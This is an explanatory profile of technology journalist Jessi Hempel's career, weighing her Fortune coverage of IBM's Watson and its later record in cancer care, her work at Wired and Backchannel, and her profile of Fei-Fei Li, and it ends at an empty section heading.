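# Jessi Hempel: a technology journalist's career and coverage of AI

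## From BusinessWeek to Fortune: how Hempel came to cover technology companies

Jessi Hempel is an American business and technology journalist. She was writing for BusinessWeek by December 2005, moved to Fortune in July 2007, and left for Wired in August 2014 as a senior writer. She later became head of editorial at Backchannel, an online publication of long technology features. The order of posts in Worth's short biography, *Jessi Hempel*, suggests that she then returned to Wired as a senior writer. By 2020 she was a senior editor at large at LinkedIn and host of its podcast about work, *Hello Monday*, according to a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers. The same biography lists an early job at TIME Asia but gives no dates. She published a memoir, *The Family Outing*, in 2022.

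Most of this work was about companies, but AI came up in Fortune stories on IBM's question-answering system Watson, a Wired profile of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and LinkedIn conversations about jobs. By the time of the Watson stories, Hempel was already in the habit of reporting on companies through long interviews with the people who ran them.

### The route into journalism

Hempel gives the fullest account of her early years in *But I only wanted to write*, an interview with Walk from about 2016. Asked whether she had always been a writer, she said that until third grade she expected to be an ice skater. That year she won a school contest with an essay about skating, which she had done once, and the principal told her she would grow up to write.

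Hempel went to Brown, according to Fortune's staff note *About Jessi Hempel* (Fisher, 2009). She studied creative writing there and found on graduating that it did not reliably pay the rent. So she taught fourth grade, worked at a nonprofit and, in 1999, did odd jobs at a dot-com for what she calls "an ungodly amount of money". She kept writing in her spare time and eventually enrolled in the journalism program at the University of California, Berkeley. None of this was training in business or technology. The dot-com job came closest, and she mentions it mainly as a joke about the period.

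Nobody gives a date for Hempel's first magazine job. Walk said that Hempel had freelanced early on and then spent twelve years at established magazines, which puts the start at about 2004. That estimate relies on an interviewer's round number, but it fits what a second acquaintance remembered. In *Jessi Hempel of Wired on Covering the Business of Technology*, van der Pool (2015) wrote that the two had met as reporters, Hempel at BusinessWeek and van der Pool at the Boston Business Journal, and had known each other for more than a decade. Hempel said in that interview that she had been in the business for fifteen years, which presumably includes her freelancing.

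### BusinessWeek

The best-documented piece from BusinessWeek is "The MySpace Generation", a December 2005 cover story that Hempel wrote with Paula Lehman. This account of it relies on a hostile review, *Talkin' 'Bout MySpace Generation* (2005), which Liz Cox Barrett wrote for the Columbia Journalism Review within days of the story. According to Barrett, the story described teenagers and people in their twenties, whom it called "Generation @", using several media at once. They sent instant messages while they listened to music and spent time in "virtual hangouts" such as MySpace. The story also reported that companies were clamoring to take part in the new social networks and that venture capitalists were investing millions.

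Barrett complained that little of this was new. BusinessWeek had run a cover on the same age group in February 1999, and had published a shorter inside article on social networks six months before the MySpace cover. In Barrett's view, the magazine had turned a page or two of material into a cover story by adding a new nickname. She also accused the business press of cheering on startups that had no way to make money.

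Most of this criticism concerns packaging, for which editors are usually more responsible than writers. The last charge concerns the reporting, but Barrett's own quotations weaken it. Hempel and Lehman had written that it was not yet clear whether the investment was a replay of the dot-com era, with large sums going into companies that lacked viable business models. The bet on MySpace turned out badly. In May 2012, a columnist wrote in Fortune's *When Zuckerberg decided Facebook is a business* (2012) that Facebook had clearly won among social networks. But social networks remained a subject for business magazines, and Hempel was still writing about them nine years later.

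Hempel's last post at BusinessWeek was innovation department editor, according to Fisher. The magazine was investing heavily in that subject. According to Cooper Hewitt's *Designing Media* (2010), Bruce Nussbaum, one of its senior editors, launched an online channel on innovation and design in 2005 and a magazine called *IN: Inside Innovation* in 2006. He wanted to help companies build cultures in which new ideas could thrive, and described the magazine as a trusted advisor and guide. Some designers doubted the new vocabulary. Design Observer's *The Road to Hell* (2006), which called Nussbaum one of design's best-placed advocates, asked in its subtitle whether that road was now "Paved with Innovation". Hempel's department was probably part of Nussbaum's effort, though this is inferred from the matching titles and dates. If so, she spent her last period at BusinessWeek in a part of the magazine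 that set out to advise companies as well as report on them.

### Long features and chief executives at Fortune

Hempel's beat at Fortune was fairly narrow at first. In 2009 Fisher described it as digital media, online advertising and social networking, which were closely connected because most social networks hoped to make their money from advertising. In the 2012 column, a colleague who called Hempel the magazine's "resident Facebook expert" cited notes from a conversation six years earlier, in which Mark Zuckerberg insisted that Facebook was a technology company and not a "media portal". Hempel responded that Facebook was increasingly a media company, since its growth depended on advertisers such as Procter & Gamble.

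Hempel's beat at Fortune widened with time. The magazine's online archive of her bylines runs to thirteen pages of about fifteen items each, or somewhere under 200 pieces. One page, covering April to July 2013, includes stories on Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Airbnb, Uber and IBM. She also returned to companies as their fortunes changed. The archive lists "Inside BlackBerry's last stand" in January 2013 and, within a year, pieces on a shake-up at the company and on the hiring plans of its chief, John Chen. Much of this work was short and quick. Her cover stories were a small share of the total, but later biographies single them out. Digital Content Next lists those on Yahoo, Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and IBM.

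The Twitter feature best shows how Hempel worked, because several people described it from different sides. *Trouble @Twitter* (Hempel, 2011), published on April 14, 2011, described boardroom power struggles, unhappy founders and constant turnover among managers. Hempel explained its origin two years later in Fortune's *Remembrance of Twitter past* (2013). People in Silicon Valley kept bringing up Twitter's lack of discipline and leadership, and she wondered why no one was writing about it. She recalled that until she started reporting, "it felt so simple I thought I was missing something."

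She then took the gossip to the people it was about. Dick Costolo, the chief executive, told her that he had asked Jack Dorsey, who first conceived of Twitter, to come back as the authority on its products, as The Next Web's *Jack Dorsey has reportedly only returned to Twitter temporarily* (2011) reported that day. Adweek's *Fortune*, a summary of the feature, quotes Peter Fenton, who sat on Twitter's board, on "a revolving door of senior leaders who leave". So one of the harshest descriptions of the company in the article came on the record from one of its own directors. Twitter could have dismissed the same remark from an anonymous employee, which is the strongest case for building a feature on interviews with a company's leaders.

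Less than two months later Biz Stone, a co-founder, gave up his management role and joined two other departed leaders, Evan Williams and Jason Goldman, in reviving the company that had created Twitter. By November Fortune was asking who was left. In 2013 the magazine recounted these events to its own credit. They support Hempel's diagnosis but don't show that the article changed anything. Williams had stepped down as chief executive the previous fall and Goldman had left in December, both before publication.

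The arrangement for the 2013 Facebook cover was friendlier. Zuckerberg talked at length with Hempel about rebuilding the company for people who used Facebook on smartphones, about a week before he announced the so-called Facebook phone. Fortune published edited excerpts on April 4, after the announcement, as Hempel (2013), in *Mark Zuckerberg*. The full story went online a week later and was the cover story of the April 29 issue. The contents page describes Hempel (2013), in *The Second coming of Facebook*, as the story of how Zuckerberg "owned up to his mistakes and retooled his company to conquer smartphones".

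A chief executive would have little reason to object to that line, which admits past error and presents it as solved just when the company had something to launch. But an editor may well have written it, and one line is weak evidence about a long article. The timing is better evidence, because Facebook gave Fortune access to its chief executive before the news was out, and Fortune had an exclusive ready when it broke. There is no record of whether the two agreed on terms, such as an embargo.

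### Brainstorm Tech and the question of access

At Fortune, Hempel also worked on stage at the magazine's technology conference, Brainstorm Tech. The conference began in July 2008 in Half Moon Bay, south of San Francisco, as a successor to a more general Fortune conference that had met in Aspen from 2001 to 2006. Its program director, Kirkpatrick (2008), described the plan in *We want Brainstorm Tech to rock!* Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Eric Schmidt of Google and other heads of companies would speak, and guests would then debate the talks in small groups and in "lunch labs" on problems such as energy and health care. Kirkpatrick considered everyone invited accomplished enough to speak, so he wanted to reduce the difference between speakers and audience.

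A year into the job, Hempel moderated the panel on advertising. The panelists worked in the industry she covered, at Microsoft, AOL's advertising business and the digital agency AKQA. According to Digital Content Next, which gives no years, she had risen to co-chair of the conference by the time she left Fortune. *Fortune's Hempel to join Wired* (Roush, 2014) reprints her farewell note, in which she said she felt lucky to have helped lead the conference.

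Hempel's reporting overlapped with the conference. In July 2013 she published a story on Uber's plans, and eight days later Fortune posted a video and transcript of its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, under her byline, though this does not prove that she asked the questions. The Fortune archive dates her story "Instagram: Big, bad, and ready to make money" to July 9, 2014. Within a week, Instagram's chief executive spoke at the conference, which had moved to Aspen, and Hempel interviewed Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed on the same program, according to the session list in Fortune's *Brainstorm Tech*. Such overlap was not unusual at the magazine. One of Kirkpatrick's session hosts in 2008 was Roy Singham of the software firm Thoughtworks, whom Kirkpatrick had recently profiled.

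This could plausibly have affected the coverage in two ways, though the public record does not allow anyone to measure either. Kirkpatrick's column promoted the conference by naming people who would attend, so Fortune had a reason to stay on good terms with them. A writer who helps run such an event has more to lose from a harsh article than one who does not. She also gets to know executives away from their press offices, and may hear things they would not say in a formal interview.

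Twitter is the closest thing to a test of whether appearing at Fortune's conference led to gentler coverage. Costolo appeared at Brainstorm Tech in 2010, before becoming chief executive. Hempel's critical feature followed the next spring and included an interview with him, so the appearance plainly did not earn Twitter a gentle article. Fortune did not hide the article before the next conference either. In June 2011 Mangalindan (2011), in *Twitter*, opened the magazine's series of previews for that summer's event by reminding readers of "boardroom shenanigans" and mentioning Hempel's story by name.

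Sabet (2011), an investor in Twitter, responded calmly and publicly the day after publication. Sabet recalled that Fortune had praised Twitter's business model as a "visionary experiment" in July 2010, called the new scrutiny "exactly how it's supposed to work," and said the company now had to prove the reporters wrong. A calm reply was also sensible for an investor, and Sabet disputed none of the facts.

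One case cannot settle whether closeness to executives harms coverage, though, and this one is not clear-cut. By Hempel's own account, the talk about Twitter was common in Silicon Valley before anyone published it, and Fortune's admiring article had appeared only nine months earlier. If closeness does harm, it is probably through stories that come late or never come, which are hard for an outsider to count. The arrangement has continued since Hempel left Fortune. *The world is transforming—fast*, a recent Fortune conference page, names two of the magazine's journalists as co-chairs, and Fortune says that since 2024 the event has had an advisory board that includes executives and investors. That board was formed ten years after Hempel left and has no bearing on her work.

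Hempel has not discussed the conference as a conflict of interest in these interviews. She told Walk that the press should help hold technology companies to the commitments they make to shareholders and customers, and that the resulting tension can benefit the public. Executives react badly to unflattering articles, she said, but "almost always come around over time" if the articles are true. Walk, who interviewed her, is a venture investor who had worked at Google and YouTube, and he introduced her as someone with whom he had shared "meals, hikes, drinks and panels".

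She also found stories through relationships of that kind. In 2015 she told van der Pool that she received about fifty pitches a day from strangers and perhaps five from people she knew, and that she wrote from roughly three publicists' pitches a year. Her stories came mostly from people she had long known and trusted, who would offer her an "early look". By then she was describing her work at Wired, but the contacts dated from before it. In her farewell note to Fortune, she had said she would keep writing about many of the same people and companies.

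## IBM's Watson: an early AI story at Fortune

Hempel's main AI story at Fortune was about IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the television quiz show Jeopardy! in early 2011. A few weeks later, in *IBM's Sam Palmisano*, a profile of the company's chief executive, Hempel (2011) wrote that Watson was at the heart of IBM's plans for long-term growth. Palmisano expected it to reach hospitals, where it could diagnose patients and recommend treatments more quickly and accurately than doctors.

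Ginni Rometty took over from Palmisano in January 2012. Hempel reported the appointment in *IBM's new chief* (2011) and Rometty's first customer conference in *IBM's Ginni Rometty looks ahead* (2012). In May 2013 she interviewed Rometty on stage at a venture capital conference, and Fortune ran an edited transcript as *Ginni Rometty reveals the future of Watson* (Hempel, 2013). Hempel introduced Watson by suggesting that it was "a much bigger thought" than a quiz show. Rometty divided the history of computing into machines that counted, machines that people could program, and Watson. "This thing learns, right?" she said. She said IBM was already working with several leading hospitals and would soon sell Watson in volume as an adviser to industries such as drugs, banking and telephones. None of the printed questions was about how well Watson worked in medicine.

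The long feature, *IBM's massive bet on Watson* (Hempel, 2013), went online four months later, on September 19, and ran in the October 7 issue. It included what Hempel called Rometty's first formal press interview as chief executive. Much of Hempel's work at Fortune depended on this kind of access.

### How Watson worked, by IBM's account

Hempel described Watson as working from text, whereas ordinary software follows a programmer's detailed instructions. Engineers loaded Watson with documents, and users asked it questions in everyday language. It then listed several possible answers, ranked by probability, with the evidence for each. Rometty called this "cognitive computing".

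The first medical product was an adviser for doctors who treat lung cancer. Mark Kris, chief of thoracic oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, built it with his colleagues and IBM researchers. They loaded it with 2 million pages from journals and clinical trials and 600,000 pieces of medical evidence. Doctors would soon be able to press a button marked "Ask Watson" and get recommendations within minutes.

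Hempel described a demonstration with an imaginary 37-year-old lung cancer patient. Watson listed three courses of treatment, with confidence ratings of 95, 45 and 8 percent. A button beside each opened the supporting material, often a highlighted passage from a journal article.

Hempel did not define these percentages, and there is no sign in the article that anyone had tested them. They could be separate estimates, such as the chance that each treatment is acceptable for this patient. They cannot be the chances that each treatment is the best one, because those would total at most 100 and these add up to 148.

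Even as separate estimates, the scores may not be calibrated. If they are calibrated, about 95 of every 100 recommendations made with 95 percent confidence should prove right. A program can put treatments in a sensible order and still score them all too high, because the order depends only on which number is larger. To check calibration, researchers have to collect many scored cases and count the right answers. That is easy on Jeopardy!, where every clue has an accepted response. It is much harder in oncology, because researchers can't observe how a patient who gets one treatment would have responded to the others. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) evaluated a later version of the product in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. They began by noting that the field has no high-quality gold standard for the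 right choice.

The figures for evidence and pages appeared in a joint press release of February 2013, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, which adds that the text came from 42 medical journals and from clinical trials. The feature may contain an error. Hempel wrote that Watson ran 240 times as fast as it had on television, but the release gives a 240 percent improvement in performance, as does Fitzgerald (2013) in *Watson's medical expertise offered commercially*. A 240 percent improvement would make Watson about 3.4 times as fast, so Fortune's number is about seventy times too large if it comes from the same claim. IBM may have improved Watson further by September, but a mistake seems more likely.

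Hempel put IBM's investment at $24 billion over eight years, spent on research and on buying data analytics startups "to build and bolster the technology". The sum therefore includes the purchase of whole companies as well as the development of one question-answering program. Hempel used it to explain what was at stake for IBM. The company's profit had grown 8 percent the previous year, to $17.6 billion, and it needed another $1.4 billion in profit to keep up that pace.

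### Who claimed what

Most of the business claims came from IBM. Rometty said Watson would create new markets and new buyers. She also said a pilot program using Watson's technology in one IBM division had cut staff attrition by 75 percent and saved $100 million. Hempel wrote that the savings included the estimated cost of recruiting and training replacements over several years, but cited no outside check on either figure. John Kelly, the head of research, hoped Watson would find things people could not, such as new drugs or metals. Another executive described a smartphone app that would identify the healthiest cereal on a supermarket shelf, and said it worked in the lab.

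IBM's customers were also enthusiastic, but mostly about what Watson might do in the future. The supermarket chain Kroger was still testing Watson in its call centers when its chief information officer said that it "can make everybody an expert". The head of BNSF Railway believed Watson would be able to detect faulty track before it broke. Kris made the most serious argument, which concerned lung cancer guidelines that told doctors to pair two drugs from a list of 16. That allows more than 100 combinations, and he estimated that doctors would not follow the guidelines more than half the time. If adherence rose by 10 to 20 percent, he said, as many as 30,000 people might live longer. But Watson was only one possible way to improve adherence, and Kris was not an independent judge of it because he was helping to build it.

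Hempel made several of the strongest technical claims herself. She wrote that Watson "learns on its own", that it grasps puns and slang, and that it programs and reprograms itself as new information arrives. She also wrote that no rival had invented anything as broad. Rometty had told her something close to the claim about learning on stage in May, but Hempel presented it in the feature as fact, without naming Rometty. There was already reason to doubt that Watson learned on its own. According to the February press release, nurses at the insurer WellPoint had spent more than 14,700 hours training Watson by hand for a related product, and Sloan Kettering's staff were training it on 1,500 lung cancer cases.

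The feature raises some doubts about Watson and IBM. Hempel mentioned a Jeopardy! question about Chicago's airports that Watson got wrong, and reported that even a basic contract cost tens of millions of dollars. She noted that IBM had missed Wall Street's profit estimates that spring, and wondered how consumers would feel about companies that could target them by name and address. But the article quotes no doctor or computer scientist from outside the project on whether the medical adviser gave good advice.

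### Skilled jobs and the steam engine

Near the end, Hempel wrote that if a computer kept getting better at absorbing human knowledge and speaking our language, it might eventually not need us much. IBM's executives had not raised this possibility in their quoted remarks. Older technology had eliminated manual jobs, but Watson might reduce the need for highly trained knowledge workers. At the time it gave oncologists a second opinion, and as it grew more reliable it might replace some of them. She expected some new jobs as well as "huge job cuts", and thought AI could affect the economy as much as the steam engine had in the 19th century.

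The argument holds only if Watson becomes reliable enough for hospitals to stop checking its work, because a second opinion saves no labor if a specialist still has to check it. Hempel also oversimplifies the contrast with older machines. Calculation was office work long before Watson, and earlier in the same article she described IBM's 405 Electric Accounting Machine, a flagship product of the 1930s and 1940s. Watson differed in putting more highly trained people at risk.

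Others at Fortune had raised the issue before, in a 2011 piece listed in the magazine's *IBM* archive under the headline "Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?" Hempel named a specific profession and described how Watson could threaten it, but she gave the subject only a paragraph and included no economist or worker to debate it. She then wrote that such questions "don't fall to IBM to answer", and closed by suggesting that someone put them to Watson. The ending is neat, but Hempel had interviewed IBM's chief executive, and the article includes no answer from Rometty about jobs.

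### Watson, Siri and *Her*

Hempel continued to cover Watson. In October, at Fortune's Most Powerful Women Summit, Rometty announced that Watson was "off to medical school" at the Cleveland Clinic, where it would help students understand medical literature. In *Ginni Rometty on research, social, and Watson*, Hempel (2013) also reported Rometty's forecast that a Watson 2.0 would see pictures and a Watson 3.0 would reason with people.

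A more personal piece, *Could Watson and Siri love like Her's Samantha?* (Hempel, 2014), followed in January 2014. It discussed Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, Samantha. Hempel recalled visiting IBM's lab in 2010, while Watson was practicing for television, and watching a programmer hold his breath over the swirling globe that served as its face. When Watson got an answer right, she thought she glimpsed exuberance. She found Apple's assistant Siri "frustratingly deficient" but felt warmly toward it for a moment when it made a joke. People slip easily into treating machines as human, she wrote, and better language processing makes it easier. Rometty had done so when she called Watson "she" on stage, as did Hempel when she called it "he" in her own writing.

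In the film, Samantha gives every sign of love, but viewers learn little about what she experiences. Hempel thought the same was true of human partners, whose feelings we can judge only from how they represent them. From this she concluded that Watson and Siri may one day fall in love. Her conclusion does not quite follow, because being unable to check anyone's feelings directly gives us no reason to think a machine loves, though it might leave us unable to tell a loving machine from a convincing imitation.

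In the same piece, Hempel wrote that when she visited the labs again in the summer of 2013, IBM's scientists were trying to teach Watson to persuade. At the time it presented information in what she called a coldly empirical way, and she asked whether its role would change if it could influence people emotionally. Her feature after that visit had presented Watson as a polite colleague who offers a second opinion. A doctor would have reason to be warier of a persuasive Watson, especially if nobody had checked its confidence scores.

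### Watson for Oncology in hospitals

Around 2014, IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, which grew out of the Sloan Kettering work. In June 2017, Fortune's *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017) described Watson as "very long on promise" and its business results as unclear. That September, the medical news site STAT published a long investigation, which also appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

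STAT's reporters found that the product worked in almost the opposite way from Hempel's description. A couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors trained Watson to make recommendations by deciding which treatments it should favor for which patients. It searched the literature only for studies to display beside those recommendations. The doctors did not train it on whether patients lived or died. At one session on bladder cancer, three oncologists and five IBM engineers worked through cases for which, one of the doctors said, there was often no trial to support a choice.

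Hempel had presented the pop-up window of evidence as part of Watson's "genius", but the evidence it showed was not always the reason for Watson's advice. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, said that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, while displaying a supporting study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

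Kris, her main medical source, had also become more cautious. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," he told STAT. New research had just changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week, and Watson could not change that fast because people had to add the literature and cases. BigDATAwire (2021) quotes a further reason he gave in 2019: what leads a physician to change a patient's care may not be a study's main point.

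In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, according to Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018), Watson recommended giving a patient with severe bleeding a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. In Fortune's *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, Morris (2018) wrote that no patients had been harmed and that the report attributed the errors to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. IBM said that the account was neither accurate nor timely, that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, and that it had released 11 software updates in the past year. Morris dated the allegations to two years earlier, but Healthcare Dive dates the slides to June and July 2017, when IBM was already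 selling the product around the world.

Published studies are more favorable to Watson than the slides, though most measure only agreement with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. In the eight studies that allowed the broader comparison, the hospital team's choice was among the treatments Watson rated "recommended" or "for consideration" in about 82 percent of cases. Agreement fell to 53 percent across all nine studies when only "recommended" treatments were counted. Even high agreement would not show that patients did better, because Watson could simply be reproducing what doctors already do.

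Suwanvecho and colleagues ran a stricter test at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. They paired Watson's options with the treatments doctors had chosen, and where the two differed, they asked a panel of oncologists to rate both without knowing which was which. Lung cancer, the subject of the demonstration Hempel saw, accounted for 88 of the 313 pairs. Of those 88, the panel rejected only Watson's option in 19, only the doctors' choice in four, and both in five. The panelists came from the same hospital and judged by its usual practice, which favored the local doctors, but several of the researchers worked for IBM. Across all cancers, when the panel accepted both options but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

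Palmisano's 2011 prediction that Watson would be more accurate than doctors was therefore wrong for the cancer IBM had worked on longest. Hempel's statement that Watson learned on its own was also wrong, at least for this product. She correctly predicted the button, and by 2017 a nurse at a Florida hospital was clicking "Ask Watson" for the oncologists there. Kris's prediction that 30,000 people would live longer remains untested, since by then IBM had not run a clinical trial or completed a study of Watson's effect on patients.

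### The sale of the health business and the question of jobs

IBM's effort to sell Watson went badly in medicine. MD Anderson, the Houston cancer center that Rometty had named on stage, spent more than three years and about $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. IBM told STAT that this project was separate from Watson for Oncology. An audit also found that MD Anderson had broken its own purchasing rules, so the technology was not the only problem. By September 2017, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row.

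In January 2022 the private equity firm Francisco Partners announced that it would buy data and software from IBM's Watson Health division (Francisco Partners, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM had paid $2.6 billion for a single health data company, Truven, in 2016. The sale ended Rometty's bet on health care, but IBM kept the core Watson technology. The business it sold became Merative, a separate company owned by Francisco Partners.

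Watson did not put oncologists out of work. At Sloan Kettering, specialists had to spend time training it and keeping it current. Watson came closest to replacing oncologists at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had none. General doctors there followed its suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time, according to a manager whose company owned most of the hospital. Watson displaced nobody there, but the case suggests how a hospital might come to rely on software for a specialist's judgment.

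Hempel's argument about jobs depended on the technology being reliable. Watson for Oncology never was, so its failure is little evidence about whether she was right. The AI systems of 2026 are far more capable and built on different methods. Much of what they do is the trained office work she had in mind, so she identified the right kind of worker. It is still unclear whether they will lead to job cuts on the scale of the steam engine's effects, a question she returned to at LinkedIn.

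## Wired, Backchannel and the profile of Fei-Fei Li

Hempel left Fortune for Wired in August 2014, seven months after her piece on *Her*. She became a senior writer covering the business of technology, working from New York with frequent trips to San Francisco. TheWrap's *Wired Hires Technology and Business Staff Writer Jessi Hempel* quotes her reasons. She had picked up her first copy of Wired in 1999, when other magazines were "lionizing companies that barely existed". She wrote that Wired looked past the hype to the technology underneath and had usually been right about the future.

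New employees tend to praise their employers, and the quoted passage includes no examples of predictions Wired got right. It was also a demanding standard for Hempel to adopt, one that her Watson feature had not always met.

### Hempel on the technology press

In July 2015, Hempel told van der Pool that she wrote long business features and, about once a week, a shorter online story that analyzed the news or offered an exclusive. She said Wired left funding announcements to the many outlets that already covered them. She preferred to go behind the scenes of a product launch or find an unusual startup. That spring she had spent several hours with Hello, which was making a sleep monitor. She was drawn to its 22-year-old founder, whom she called "a great character".

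The print magazine covered consumer technology almost exclusively, and its editors wanted strong narratives and strong characters. Every few weeks the staff met to consider about a dozen ideas, and a story went ahead only if a writer or editor fell in love with it. AI probably fit these tastes poorly in 2015, since much of it was still academic research or business software, but a profile of a researcher would give readers a person to follow.

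Hempel thought the hardest thing for a journalist was to stand out. She said most reporters had so little time for reporting that they ended up repackaging other people's stories. Wired discouraged its writers from looking at page views, but a team of editors worked to increase traffic, and she said the site could not compete without them.

Her interview with Walk the following year was more about the role of the press. She wanted journalists to hold companies to their commitments and to explain how companies use their customers' data, "for the good, and for the bad", a subject she had touched on in the Watson feature. She also wanted better reporting on where high startup valuations come from, what they represent and how they affect a company's prospects and employees.

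Valuations need explaining. If an investor pays $10 million for a tenth of a startup, the price implies that the whole company is worth $100 million, although nobody has offered that much for it. Employees who accept shares as part of their pay are relying on that figure. Valuations usually appear in news stories about funding rounds, which Wired left to others, so it would have to explain them in longer pieces.

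Neither interview covered AI. Hempel told Walk that the gap between technology workers and the press had widened as the industry grew from a disruptor into a main engine of the economy. She also said that journalists underestimate how much a big publication helps them, and gave Wired's travel budget and editors as examples. A few months later she moved to a much smaller publication that Wired's owner had just bought.

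### Running Backchannel

Technology journalist Steven Levy left Wired in 2014 to found Backchannel with the online publishing platform Medium. In June 2016 Wired's owner, Condé Nast, announced that it had bought Backchannel from Medium and would put it in a new Wired Media Group with Wired and the technology site Ars Technica. Levy moved with Backchannel, Sandra Upson stayed on as its executive editor, and Hempel transferred to it from Wired. "We intend to make money," Levy wrote in a post quoted in MediaPost's *Conde Nast Buys Backchannel, Beefs Up Tech Reach*.

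Sources differ on Hempel's title, but "head of editorial" has the best support. It appears in the biographies from Worth and Digital Content Next, while some accounts have "editorial director". Adweek reported in 2016 that she would be "overseeing editorial", and Axios called her the editor a year later. She ran the publication with Levy and Upson.

Backchannel stayed on Medium for its first year under Condé Nast and depended on advertising. In January 2017 Medium switched from advertising to subscriptions, and several publications left. Hempel announced Backchannel's departure that June. According to Axios' *Publishers flee Medium amid business model changes*, she said Medium was "no longer as focused on helping publications like ours profit". Adweek reported that Backchannel would move to Wired's website in a little over a week, as a weekly digital magazine.

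Scott Rosenberg, who edited at Backchannel while Upson was on leave, recalled working with Levy, Hempel and their team from July until Thanksgiving 2017. In *Where did 2017 go?* (Rosenberg, 2017), he described Backchannel as "a sort of magazine-within-a-magazine at Wired". Hempel therefore held the post from June 2016 until at least November 2017. Neither biography gives the date she went back to writing for Wired.

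Rosenberg also listed the fourteen stories he wrote in those months. Three were about AI: one on the software company Salesforce, one on security software, and an interview with the researcher Kate Crawford about why AI still lacked an "ethics transplant". Another examined "total addressable market", startups' estimates of all the sales they could conceivably make, which Rosenberg considered largely fictional. That story was close to the reporting on valuations Hempel had asked for. The list covers only Rosenberg's work and doesn't show what Hempel commissioned, but AI was a regular subject at the publication she helped run.

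Wired was also paying more attention to AI. Its new editor, Nick Thompson, told Nieman Lab in 2017 that AI and machine learning had "exploded" since he last covered Silicon Valley. That year Wired hired Tom Simonite from MIT Technology Review to cover AI, starting on June 5. In a statement reprinted by Talking Biz News, Thompson called AI "the single biggest source of change". Hempel wrote about AI as a business and feature writer, so she did not have to follow the research every week and could wait for a person whose story suited a long article.

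### The profile of Fei-Fei Li

Hempel profiled Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist also known for her work at Google. This account of the profile relies on a short notice from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-founded. The notice, dated November 10, 2018, lists the title as *Fei-Fei Li's Quest to Make AI Better for Humanity* (Hempel, 2018) and Hempel as the contributor. According to its two-sentence summary, the biases of AI's creators are "getting hard-coded into its future", and Li plans to fix this by "rebooting the field she helped invent".

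An editor may have written those lines, and an institute is unlikely to advertise criticism of its own founder. The notice doesn't show whom else Hempel interviewed or whether she doubted that Li's plan would work.

The summary also exaggerates Li's part in AI. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, Li said that the field was 60 or 70 years old and that she had become interested in it about 25 years earlier. She did help create data-driven image recognition, which is probably what the summary means. "Hard-coded" is also misleading, because programmers seldom write bias into an AI system, which usually learns it from the examples they give it.

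Li has since explained her ideas in many interviews, which are a better source for them than the notice. Hempel's decision to profile her does not show that Hempel shares Li's views.

### Li on biased data and human-centered AI

Li is best known for ImageNet, a large database of labeled pictures. Researchers show a program the pictures and have it predict each label. When it is wrong, they slightly adjust its internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. After training on enough pictures, the program can label new ones. But it also learns any imbalance in the collection. If most of the pictures labeled "doctor" showed men, for example, the program could come to treat a male face as a sign of a doctor.

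Critics have faulted ImageNet for bias and for including harmful photographs. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* (November 2023), Li accepted that it was imperfect. She said it takes people to point out such flaws, and "this is why we need diverse voices". She added that researchers understood the role of data far better than they had in 2009, when she and her colleagues first drew attention to it.

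Around 2014, Li became concerned that a very narrow group was developing a technology that could affect everyone, according to Stanford HAI's *Bill Gates joins graduates of Stanford AI4ALL in a fireside chat* (2019). She later co-founded AI4ALL, a nonprofit that tries to bring a wider range of students into the field. She raised the same concern in MIT Technology Review's *Put Humans at the Center of AI* (2017), when she was chief scientist of AI at Google's cloud business.

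A more varied team is more likely to notice that a group is missing from the data. But someone still has to measure how often the system fails for that group and collect better examples, and the employer has to accept the delay. Recruiting alone would therefore not fix the problem described in the summary of Hempel's profile.

Li's broader program is human-centered AI. In New America's *Fei Fei Li* (2019), she said that the groundwork for the Stanford institute began in early 2017 and that it officially launched in spring 2019, a few months after Hempel's profile came out. In the 2024 interview, Li explained human-centered AI by saying that AI is a tool whose only values are those of the people who make and use it. She said developers should therefore consider its effects on individuals, communities and society. AI can support or damage a person's dignity, work and creativity. It can help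 a community or worsen bias against it. Across society, it may speed up drug discovery and also spread disinformation. She believes in higher productivity but said it "doesn't automatically translate into shared prosperity".

This is a useful list of what to check, but it offers little help when the levels conflict. Software that lets a hospital treat more patients with fewer staff would be good for society and bad for the people who lose their jobs. Part of Li's answer is to give public bodies the money and computers to test AI the way researchers study drugs. Most people do not know how ibuprofen works, she said, but they trust it because public and private researchers have studied it. Hospitals were using Watson for Oncology before IBM had run a clinical trial, which shows why such testing matters.

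Stanford filed Hempel's profile of Li under health care. Li's ambitions in that field are more modest than those of IBM, which wanted Watson to take on work that requires a specialist's judgment. After decades of caring for ill parents, Li wants AI that can notice a patient falling and alert a person, or watch for changes in lab results. She mostly talks about relieving nurses, who are in short supply.

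### Present harms and the risk of losing control

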